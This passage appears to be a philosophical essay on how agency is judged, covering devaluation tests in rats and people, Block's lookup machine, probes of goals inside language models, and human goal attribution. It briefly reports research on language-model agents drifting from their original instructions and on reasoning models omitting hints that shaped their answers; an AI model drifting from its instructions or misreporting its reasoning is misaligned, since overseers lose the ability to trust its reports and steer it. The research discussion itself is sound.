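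2. Away from the lever, the experimenters let the rat eat pellets and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few rounds, it refuses the pellets.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing now produces nothing. The experimenters count how often it presses.

Adams and Dickinson used this method in the early 1980s, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They also gave their rats another food. Rats that become ill after eating that food are just as sick as rats that become ill after eating the pellets, but they still have a reason to press for pellets. If they press more, sickness alone can't explain the difference.

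The experimenters withhold the food in the last step so that the rat can't learn anything new about the lever. If pellets still came, the rat might stop pressing because a press had just led to a disgusting taste, and an animal with no idea what the lever was for could learn to stop in the same way. When no food comes, the rat has never experienced a press followed by a disgusting pellet. To press less than the comparison rats, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are disgusting.

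A rat that keeps pressing is harder to interpret. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that the animal has to know that the action earns the outcome and be able to judge the outcome by its current needs. The experimenter may be wrong about those needs, for instance by assuming that a rat that isn't very hungry no longer wants pellets. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that making rats less hungry has no detectable effect on their pressing in the test unless they have already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. The rats apparently have to learn that pellets are worth less on a full stomach, and an experimenter who didn't know this could mistake their ignorance for a habit.

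### Making the action useless

Contingency degradation leaves the reward as good as it was but makes the action useless for getting it. Suppose that a rat gets a pellet in 5% of the seconds in which it presses and in none of the others. Pressing raises its chance of a pellet by 5 percentage points. The experimenter then starts to deliver pellets in 5% of the other seconds too, so the food comes just as often whether or not the rat presses, and pressing raises the chance by

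5% − 5% = 0

A rat that presses to get food should now press less. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger version in which responding prevents the reward. In the example, pellets would come only in seconds when the rat doesn't press, so pressing would lower the chance of a pellet by 5 percentage points.

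The experimenter can't withhold food in this test, because the free food is what makes pressing useless. The rat can therefore learn during the test, so a slow decline in pressing is weaker evidence than a decline after devaluation, which is tested without food.

### Habits in rats and people

Rats with moderate training press a lever less for devalued food, but after much more training they keep pressing for food they no longer want. Psychologists call this a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever or the cage triggers the action whatever the outcome is now worth. Devaluation also tends to have less effect on rats that got their food at varying intervals, where pressing faster brought them little more, than on rats whose food depended on the number of presses.

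One would expect people to form habits in the same way, but this has been hard to show in the laboratory. In a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, 31 people learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for three days kept responding for that snack more than those who had trained for one. de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect:

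| Attempt | What people learned | Repetitions of each cue | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 students pressed pedals to avoid shocks to either wrist | 2 or 33 | The experimenters disconnected one wrist |
| 2 | 72 people pressed pedals to avoid a loud noise in either ear | 4, 48 or 96 | The experimenters removed one earpiece |
| 3 | 43 people pressed keys to win four kinds of coin | 32 or 160 | A "stock market crash" made two kinds of coin cost points |
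| 4 and 5 | People pressed keys for snacks, as in the 2009 study | As in the 2009 study | People ate one snack until they were full |

All five attempts failed. In the shock experiment, responses fell by an average of 74 percentage points for the disconnected wrist and 2 points for the other wrist, and longer training made no significant difference. In the noise experiment, the people with the most practice were, if anything, better at ignoring the missing earpiece than those with half as much.

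These failures affect how we should interpret results from patients. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for devalued outcomes, and one explanation is that they form habits too easily. But if extra practice doesn't produce this behaviour in healthy people, a more likely explanation may be that the patients' goals have too little control over what they do. A simple devaluation test can't distinguish these explanations, since either would make patients keep responding.

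Later experiments had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on people's phones and found that habits grew with training. The most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they got more training and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after about an hour of practice, although the experimenters had to exclude about half the participants in one experiment and about 30% in another. Molinero and colleagues found that contingency degradation failed to detect habits in people. People probably do form habits of this kind, but whether a test shows them depends a good deal on the task.

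An overtrained rat that presses a lever out of habit is still an agent. A devaluation test examines one action at one moment and gives the rat no time to learn. The rat would presumably stop pressing eventually if something unpleasant followed every press, so a test that allowed time for learning might give a different result.

### Would it have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition, on which something is an agent if it would have followed a different policy had its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to make a profit is an agent because it would set a different price if its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, even if it blocks the pipe well, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

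Their main example is a mouse on ice, which can go left or right. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that someone changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. Going right now succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that wants the cheese should switch to going left. It should also switch if q stays at 0.9 but the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25. If both change, it should go right again. The mouse has to know about these changes, and Kenton and colleagues suggest letting it learn about them over repeated trials.

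Further changes can show what the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose the cheese now turns up just as often no matter where the mouse is. If the mouse still adapts to how slippery the ice is, it must care about being in a certain square. If it stops adapting, it only cared about its position as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like these identify the agents in a system and what they want, but only under strong assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best possible choice after every change. A real mouse may fail to adapt because it learns slowly, so it is still hard to tell whether a mouse that doesn't adapt lacks the goal or the ability to pursue it.

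### Who does the adapting?

Suppose an engineer changes a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Because the thermostat never changes its rule, it is not an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it to switch the heater on when the room was hot. So Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

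They say much the same about a network trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Suppose a network has learned to steer a cart to a charger, and someone then swaps the wires to the cart's left and right motors. The finished network sends the same signals as before, so the cart drives away from the charger. If the wires had been swapped during training, the network would have learned to send the opposite signals. So the network together with its training process is an agent, but the finished network alone generally is not.

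In both cases, whatever made the system does the adapting. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This seems partly right, but it would count too many things as agents. A plumber who cuts a stone to block a pipe would have cut a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the stone together with the plumber would count as an agent too. It seems more natural to say that only the plumber has a goal. The network is a less obvious case, since no person chose its responses and the algorithm kept them because of their effects. Knowing this helps explain the network's behavior and predict what a retrained version would do, but it doesn't show that the finished network will respond when the effects change.

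Language models make the distinction harder to apply. A model's weights stay the same while people use it, but it may send the opposite signals if someone tells it that the wires are crossed. If its policy is a rule that maps the cart's position to a signal, the policy has changed. But if the situation includes everything the model has read, it is following the same rule in a new situation. The same is true of the mouse, because a full enough description of how it learns would also be a rule that never changes. So whether something has adapted depends on how much the observer counts as part of the situation.

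### What the experimenter has to choose

These tests rely on counting lever presses rather than on introspection, so two observers will get the same number. But the experimenters have to choose which outcome to devalue. If they devalue the pellets and the rat keeps pressing, they have shown only that it isn't pressing for the pellets. It may be pressing for something else, such as the click of the lever.

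Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own method's results also depend on how the system is described. If a researcher leaves the cheese out of the list of variables, the method will report that the mouse wants to be in the right-hand square. The number of agents can change with the level of detail. Some learning programs consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. A detailed description contains two agents, one whose goal is to act on the estimates and one whose goal is to make them accurate, while a coarser description contains a single agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

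The verdict depends partly on the observer, who chooses the outcome, the level of detail and how long the system has to adapt. Two researchers who agree on these choices should get the same result, regardless of how much like a person either finds the animal.

### Devaluation tests for language models

No one seems to have published a full devaluation experiment on a language model, but Schulz and Scheuber propose one in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026). Experimenters would train two identical copies of a language-model agent, one briefly and one at length, by rewarding certain responses to cues. They would then make the outcome worthless, either by telling the agent so or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, and test both copies without feedback. If the agent has formed a habit through repetition, only the copy with long training should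 keep responding, and its knowledge of which response earns which outcome should remain intact. If goals only weakly control the agent's behavior, both copies should keep responding and their knowledge of the outcomes should be poor.

Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on text about habits, so it might persist after long training in an experiment because that text describes people doing so. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber would give another copy of the model a written account of the experiment's training instead of the training itself. If that copy also persisted, the experiment couldn't distinguish a habit from a continuation of the text the model had learned from. They would also try to switch off the part of the network that links cues directly to responses, though it may not be possible to find such a part. If switching it off restored the model's sensitivity to the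 outcome, that would be better evidence of a habit, because the model's input text would be unchanged.

Schulz and Scheuber also report their own experiment, which is closer to contingency degradation. They trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and earned equally many rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. So whether its actions had consequences affected the model, at least during training. But the experiment measured later learning, not whether the model would give up an action that had become useless. They also didn't test a copy that had only read the history.

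The closest parallel to overtraining is in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), where agents pursued another goal for a while before returning to the one in their original instructions. The longer they had spent on the other goal, the further they drifted from the original one. When the experimenters applied no other pressure, agents that described a changed goal nearly always described a mixture of the two. The agents may have carried on because a long run of one kind of action makes more of the same a likely continuation, since their training had already ended and the record of what they had done was still in their context. The result nonetheless resembles a habit that outlasts its purpose.

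## Internal deliberation as a condition of agency

When a language model drifts from its instructions, we can't tell from more behaviour of the same kind whether it has something like a habit or is only continuing its text. Some people conclude that behaviour is never enough for agency and that something must also happen inside a system before it acts. The system might have to represent its goal, weigh one action against another, or decide what to do.

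### Block's lookup machine

The best-known argument against relying on behaviour concerns intelligence, in the sense of having any thought or reason at all. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, starts from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He removes the judge, because people are easy to fool. (The secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.) That leaves a purely behavioural definition, on which a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks whatever. Block then describes a machine that meets it:

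1. Programmers list every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour.
2. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always makes sense. For consistency, they might give the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
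4. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

Repeating a question won't expose the machine, because it looks up the whole conversation so far and not just the last remark. Yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, so that his brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

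Block extends the idea from conversation to action. If a robot's eyes deliver only dot pictures of limited detail, it can see only a finite number of things in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a sensible movement for every sequence of pictures. Such a robot could pass all the behavioural tests described so far. It would walk round a wall to reach a lamp, and it would stop pressing a lever for food that had made it ill. On Dennett's 1981 view it would be a believer. Kenton and colleagues could answer that the programmers did the adapting in advance, but that answer already relies on where the behaviour came from.

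Block allows that other minds could work differently from ours. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, although their psychology is based on quite different principles, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument rules out one kind of process without requiring any particular kind, so he has little to say about what the machine lacks. He calls it "richness" of information processing, and suggests that it may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem solving.

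Dennett replied that nobody could build the machine. Block gives a rough figure himself. He assumes, arbitrarily, that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which makes

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

strings. The programmers could save space by storing one reply to each remark in a branching tree. Only the judge's fifty remarks would then multiply the possibilities, but that still makes 10^750 branches. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, and the tree outgrows that number at the judge's sixth remark. So if a machine really did keep up an unrestricted conversation, Dennett argued, it would have to make up its replies as it went along by working out what the remarks meant. A blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), calls memorization the best argument against such tests, and introduces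 a paper with the title "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines".

Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He and Dennett both seem to be right. Dennett's point makes behaviour excellent evidence of inner processing, but anyone who uses it as such evidence has agreed that inner processing matters. Block similarly argues that amending the definition to exclude systems that need an astronomically large search adds a condition on inner processing.

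*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. To defend behavioural criteria of agency in the same way, one would have to find a fault in the robot's behaviour, and Block designed the robot to have none.

Block is less persuasive about a different machine, which calculates the path of every particle in someone's body and uses the results to make a robot act as that person would. He thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, because it is computing trajectories and not doing philosophy. But it has no stored answers, and its calculation tracks everything that happens in the person's brain while she thinks, so it is much harder to be sure that nothing in it counts as thought.

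Even if some inner process is necessary, it ought to make a difference somewhere. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, describes explaining philosophers' ideas to the builders of Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. If someone told them that Cog needed a special inner ingredient, they would want to know what would go wrong without it, such as whether Cog would blunder about or fail to learn what they wanted it to learn. It is fair to ask the same question about the requirements philosophers have proposed for agency.

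### From representing an outcome to endorsing a motive

The least demanding requirement is that a system represents the outcome it acts to bring about. A thermostat arguably does this, since the position of its dial represents a temperature, but some animals may not. El-Gaby and colleagues found brain cells in mice that tracked the animal's progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal by representing its progress without representing the goal. They also imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow. Its goal depends partly on what the yellow things around it are, so nobody could identify the whole goal from its brain alone.

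A stricter condition for agency is that the system compares options. AlphaGo's policy network doesn't do this on its own, but AlphaGo as a whole does, because it also searches through possible continuations. A system that looks ahead can avoid a trap that its first response would have led into. But if comparing options were the essence of agency, a chess program that examines millions of positions per move would be a better example of an agent than any person.

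Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that a plan is more than a strong desire. Suppose that on Monday a woman decides to take the early train on Friday. She no longer weighs up the alternatives every day. She has to work out the means, such as setting an alarm, and she turns down a breakfast meeting that would clash with the train. Merely wanting to take the train would not have these effects. A chess program that starts a new search at every move has no plan in Bratman's sense, however far ahead it searches, because it drops its earlier line as soon as another scores higher.

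Language models can write plans down, but they don't always use the record. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of their grids, they gave the model a history of its own moves, but it still walked towards dead ends it had already seen. It reasoned almost entirely about the next step and almost never about its past moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, showed the same narrow focus. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the models had not trained on similar problems, which would mean that they lacked the ability to do the task, not the goal.

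The most demanding requirement, caring which of one's desires wins, comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). It describes one addict who wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him, and another who doesn't care which of his desires wins. Frankfurt called a creature that never cares about this a wanton and held that it is not a person. His later paper *The Problem of Action* (1978) contrasts a spider that moves its own legs with one whose legs move because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider guides its movements, and it doesn't need an opinion about its motives to do so. So caring which desire wins may be necessary for being a person, but even Frankfurt didn't think it necessary for acting.

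### Tiers and profiles

The psychologist Michael Tomasello arranges a similar series by evolution. *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) uses living animals as models of ancestral ones:

| Kind of agent | Model animal | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Lizards | Directs its behaviour at a goal and adjusts it by feedback |
| Intentional | Squirrels | An executive level that considers possible actions before acting and can hold some back |
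| Rational | Great apes | A further level that monitors and evaluates the animal's own decisions |
| Socially normative | Humans | Goals and standards that individuals share with others |

Tomasello treats executive control as a separate level above the machinery that pursues a goal. A squirrel that hesitates before a jump is supervising a process that would run unsupervised in a lizard. On his account, the ability to compare options first appears in squirrels, and something a little like Frankfurt's evaluation of motives first appears in apes. Since the lizard is already an agent, deliberation distinguishes one kind of agent from another.

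In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reward meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Those that also use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something more, which he thinks we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Leonard Dung, also a philosopher, reaches a comparable view in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, but he describes each system by a profile rather than a position on a single scale. The profile has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A chess program would score well on planning within a game and poorly on impact, and a thermostat would do roughly the reverse. A profile is more informative than a yes or no, although someone still has to decide which dimensions to include.

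Whether agency requires internal deliberation can matter morally. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues discuss two ways an AI system might come to matter for its own sake, through consciousness or through "robust agency". Robust agency is the ability to pursue goals through states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions, perhaps together with the ability to reflect on those states or assess them rationally. Their argument from robust agency has a moral premise, that robust agency is enough for moral status, and a factual one, that certain kinds of planning and reasoning are enough for robust agency and will exist in AI systems before long. They argue that there is a realistic chance that both premises are true, and that developers should prepare for it.

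Many philosophers reject the moral premise because they think that only a being that can feel has interests. If nothing is ever good or bad for a chess program, it is hard to see how we could wrong it by switching it off in a winning position. A defender can reply that frustrating someone's considered plans wrongs her even if she never finds out or feels any worse. That is plausible for people, but people can feel, so the example doesn't show that plans would matter in a being that couldn't. Researchers can investigate the factual premise, unlike the moral one, by looking inside the systems.

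### Looking for goals inside a language model

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the idea that a goal-directed policy looks like the solution to some reward and not like a random set of moves. Their score is

G = P(policy | someone chose a reward and solved for it) / P(policy | someone picked moves at random)

A classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy can estimate this ratio. If it gives a policy an 80% chance of having come from a reward, then G = 0.8/0.2 = 4. The test used 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The best clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that solved for a reward stayed less often and tended to visit states from which they could reach more others.

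A variant of the score compares policies that solve for a few scattered rewards with policies that solve for many, on the theory that scarce rewards require more foresight. For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced rewards with training signals. They further trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on mathematics problems. "Dense" training used every token (a word or part of one) in a text to correct the model, while "sparse" training used only one or ten random tokens. They then trained a classifier to tell dense from sparse training by the models' internal activity. When they tried it on models trained on a different set of problems, it rated the one-token models as most sparse, then the ten-token models, then the dense ones.

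So the training left a trace that carried over to new material, but this falls far short of showing that the models have goals. A single reward at the exit of a maze forces a system to look ahead, but correcting one random token in a text doesn't obviously do so. The classifier may have detected only how much correction each model had received. Xu and Rivera call their results preliminary and accept that it is hard to establish which models are goal-directed.

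Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this kind of search can succeed, because different systems may pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tested whether a classifier could tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This result is a reason not to expect all systems to encode goals in the same way, but it is only weak evidence against the other studies. Sorting points into two groups is a goal only in a thin sense, and Xu and Rivera read the activity of closely related copies of one model, not the weights of separately trained networks.

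Arghal and colleagues looked for something closer to deliberation in GPT-OSS-20B. They tested whether the model's internal activity encoded a map of the grid and a planned route, and whether these changed as the model reasoned. On grids of 7 to 15 squares a side, they used probes to classify each square as agent, goal, wall or open floor from its coordinates and the model's internal activity. On grids with 11 squares a side, a small neural network classified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Even on the largest grids, the probes placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but they recovered the walls less well.

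After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, but information about the next move became easier to find. A second kind of probe, which predicted all the coming moves at once, got the first one right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after, against 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, it got the first five right in 7.3% of cases, against about 0.1% for random guessing, although a guesser who knew that routes often run straight would do better. Larger probes were not consistently more accurate, which suggests that the probes weren't solving the maze themselves. The model seems to go from a rough representation of the whole grid to a more precise one of the next step, which is roughly what one would expect of something that was deciding what to do.

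The model's mistakes partly fit this picture. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the map the probe recovered, as if the model were acting sensibly on a faulty belief. Yet in most conditions the true grid predicted the model's moves better than the recovered map did. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of moves were best on the true grid and 90.1% were best on the map. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improves the fit, but it also makes it easier for any given move to count as right.

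A probe can show that a system contains information, but not that the system uses it, just as a statue's shadow can show the time without the statue using it. To find out whether the model used its map, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. If the map guided the model, its moves should have changed to fit the new grid. They did not change when the experimenters altered a single layer of the network at the places where the probes had read the map. They changed only when the experimenters altered every layer at once, at either the text of the grid or just before the answer. The map may still be part of something spread more widely through the network, but nobody has yet shown that it guides the model's moves.

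A probe also detects only what it was trained to detect. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model was drawn to the useless key because it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't always suppress this association. The map probes had no category for keys, so they could have shown a good representation of the goal even while something else was leading the model away from it.

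### Acting without deliberating

Finding that deliberation controls what one system does would not show that a system without it is not an agent. A tennis player returning a fast serve has no time to compare options, and a practised driver changes gear in the middle of a conversation. Both are actions, unlike blinking at a puff of air. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle pointed out that requiring prior thought for every intelligent act leads to a regress. Thinking about what to do can itself be done well or badly, so it would need earlier thinking to guide it, and that thinking would need more.

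Weakening the requirement, so that an agent only has to be capable of deliberating, doesn't explain why the tennis player's stroke is an action and a blink isn't. The player could have stopped to think on another occasion, and years of deliberate practice shaped her stroke, but the person who blinks can deliberate too. Frankfurt's idea of guidance explains the difference better, because the player would have moved her racket differently if the ball had swerved. A lizard chasing a fly would also adjust its movements if the fly swerved.

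The deliberation we can read sometimes omits part of what produced the act. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions for language models, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. These omissions don't show that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer. Arghal and colleagues report that by the time GPT-OSS-20B had finished reasoning about a grid, it gave nearly all the probability to a single move.

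People's explanations of their choices can leave out something that influenced them. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and none of them mentioned the position. The shoppers were still agents, so we can't require an agent's stated reasons to be complete.

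Deliberation is useful. A system that compares outcomes before it acts can cope with some situations that neither training nor evolution prepared it for, and one that keeps to a plan can finish tasks that take more than a day. These are reasons to think that deliberation makes an agent more capable, not that agency requires it. A lizard that has never weighed two options still catches flies. Our own deliberation is easy to notice because it is slow and partly in words, while we notice very little of what guides our hand to a glass. If we look for agency by looking for deliberation, we will find it most easily in systems that write out their reasoning, whether or not the writing controls what they do.

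## How the observer's own psychology enters the criteria

People attribute goals to things quickly, often without meaning to, even if they have never thought about what an agent is. Philosophers and scientists check their criteria of agency against these judgements, so the habits behind the judgements can end up in the criteria.

### How people attribute goals

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They animated the figures by moving pieces of cardboard a little between exposures.

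The experimenters asked 34 students simply to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people and in two cases birds. The exception kept almost entirely to geometry, but even she called the large triangle "he" and wrote that it broke through the sides after "finding no opening".

They told a second group of 36 to interpret the figures as people. Of these, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house for protection or to escape. The viewers agreed less about why the triangles fought. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, 11 blamed the large triangle's character, and one saw a mother punishing her children for coming home late. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied more and included a prisoner escaping his executioner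 and two parents arguing over a child.

The chase and the fight seem to depend closely on how the figures move, since nearly everyone saw them, while the love story depends more on the viewers. Heider and Simmel used some of the same language as their viewers, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow. This fits Dennett's idea that talk of beliefs and desires can describe a pattern compactly. But the figures were pieces of cardboard with no desires, and the pattern was there because the two psychologists had moved them as if they had some.

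What people see in the film also depends on their brains. Theriault and Young, in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, mention a patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She described the shapes mostly by their movements and used far fewer words about feelings and social relations than healthy people did.

Before infants can talk about moving shapes, they expect some of them to act efficiently. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, repeatedly showed infants a small circle that jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters removed the rectangle. They then looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it went straight across, although the straight path was the new one. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, so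 these infants had apparently expected the circle to take the shortest route. Infants who had first seen the circle jump when the rectangle wasn't in its way showed no such difference.

Infants may not attribute any beliefs or desires, although the title uses Dennett's term. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, suggest that an infant relates the jump to its outcome and the obstacle as she herself sees them. The outcome explains the jump if jumping is the most justifiable way to reach it. She needs to think about beliefs only later, when someone acts on a mistake and the real situation doesn't explain the action. Csibra and Gergely admit that their results don't rule out a simple attribution of desire. But 9-month-olds also passed the test, well before there is other evidence that children understand beliefs, and infants gave similar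 results when the shapes lacked the usual signs of life, such as moving by themselves.

*The practical other* (2018) argues that young children explain actions by what there is good reason to do, as the children see it. In a standard test, someone moves Max's chocolate without him seeing, and children under about four usually say he will look where the chocolate really is. The paper also objects that Csibra and Gergely leave out values. To understand why someone goes to the cafeteria, we have to see both that eating would be good for her and that the cafeteria is an efficient place to get food. If this is how we ordinarily think, we will find it hard to recognise a goal when we can't see any point in it.

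### The figure at the fork

In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum turned the expectation of efficiency into a model of adults' judgements. They showed people a figure moving through a maze with three possible goals, and asked at various points how likely each goal was. The model assumes that observers know how a fairly rational agent would move towards each goal, and reason backwards by Bayes' rule:

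P(goal | moves) ∝ P(moves | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose that a figure comes to a fork. Goal A is 4 steps away on the left path and 6 on the right, and for goal B it is the other way round. Each step costs one unit of utility, and the figure chooses like the noisy optimiser in the MEG measure. With β = 1, a figure that wants A goes left with probability

e^−4 / (e^−4 + e^−6) ≈ 0.88

and one that wants B goes left with probability 0.12. If both goals were equally likely at first, an observer who sees it go left should be 88% sure that it wants A. With β = 0.5, she should be only 73% sure. The same move therefore supports different conclusions depending on how rational she takes the figure to be.

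Baker and colleagues chose the β that best fitted people's answers. Their most successful model in the first experiment let the figure's goal change along the way, and its estimates correlated with people's at above 0.9. This is good evidence about how people interpret moving figures, but no evidence that the figures want anything. If a creature took longer routes for reasons of its own, both the model and people would infer the wrong goal.

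The model also needs a list of possible goals. Michael and Christensen (2016) point out in *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading* that one action can have many outcomes, so an observer needs to know the context to tell which one is the goal. Someone who reaches for a tap probably wants to turn it on if it is off, and off if it is running. If Jenny's pencil breaks while she is writing, we expect her to reach for a pen, but only because we know what pens are for.

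Butterfill and Apperly (2016), in *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, suggest a faster way to identify some goals. When we watch someone reach for a cup, the processes that would plan our own reach may generate expectations about hers. If her hand does something else, the error weakens our impression that the cup is her goal. They offer this as a testable conjecture. If it is right, we can identify a goal this way only if our own motor system can represent the outcome, which depends on what we are able to do. An observer with hands would then have an advantage in recognising the goals of other creatures with hands.

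### Treating a thing as an agent and believing that it is one

In a study by Adam Waytz and colleagues, described by Theriault and Young, people watched videos of robots doing things such as clearing dishes from a table. The experimenters stopped each video and offered two possible endings, such as the robot putting the dishes in a drawer or on the counter. Some people had to choose, with a bonus for being right, while others only read the options. The people who had to choose later rated the robots higher on having a mind of their own, consciousness, intentions and emotions. Both groups saw the robots do the same things, so the difference came from the viewers' task. We can't tell from this result whether thinking of the robots this way helped anyone predict them.

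People may also talk as if a machine had a mind but deny that it has one when asked. Thellman and Ziemke describe experiments by Fiala and colleagues in which people could say that a robot either "identified" or "knew" the location of a box, and preferred descriptions that didn't attribute mental states. Asking people about a robot's mind is therefore a poor way to find out how they predict its behaviour, because they may think the question is about what robots really are.

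*Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) reports a survey of 300 people in the United States, 67% of whom allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT had experiences. People who used it more gave higher ratings. These answers concern experience, so they don't show whether attributing goals to ChatGPT helps anyone predict what it does.

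The intentional stance can even make predictions worse. Theriault and Young give the example of Garry Kasparov's chess matches against IBM's Deep Blue. In an earlier match, Kasparov had used what he knew of the program's workings to steer it into unfamiliar positions. In 1997, near the end of a game he was winning, a bug made the program move at random, and it played a disastrous rook move. Kasparov couldn't explain the move and apparently suspected a trick or an extraordinary ability to see ahead.

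### Stich against Dennett

The observer in Dennett's theory predicts people by asking what a rational agent would do. Stich replies that we usually expect people to reason roughly as we do, mistakes included. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet good at doing sums in his head, not that he is cheating or believes a quarter is worth 23 cents. An ideally rational system would not get the sum wrong, so a notion of belief that applies only to such systems can't describe what happened.

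On Stich's account, to say that the boy believes something is to say that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it. The states have to be similar partly in what each of us would infer from them. We sometimes get arithmetic wrong ourselves, so the boy is easy to understand. Otto, a factory worker in another of Stich's examples, is much harder to understand. He has memorised the rule that a red light means evacuating the building. He sees the light and is paying attention, but says it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. We can't imagine doing that, so we look for a hidden motive or doubt that he learned the rule.

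As a creature's inferences become less like ours, it gets harder to say what it believes, until we can't comfortably say it. If Stich is right, our failure to interpret something may show only that it is very unlike us. A machine might use stored information to reach its ends by steps that no person would take, and our ordinary vocabulary of belief would be little help in describing it. It could still respond to changes in the consequences of its actions, so a devaluation test might detect goals that we couldn't put into words.

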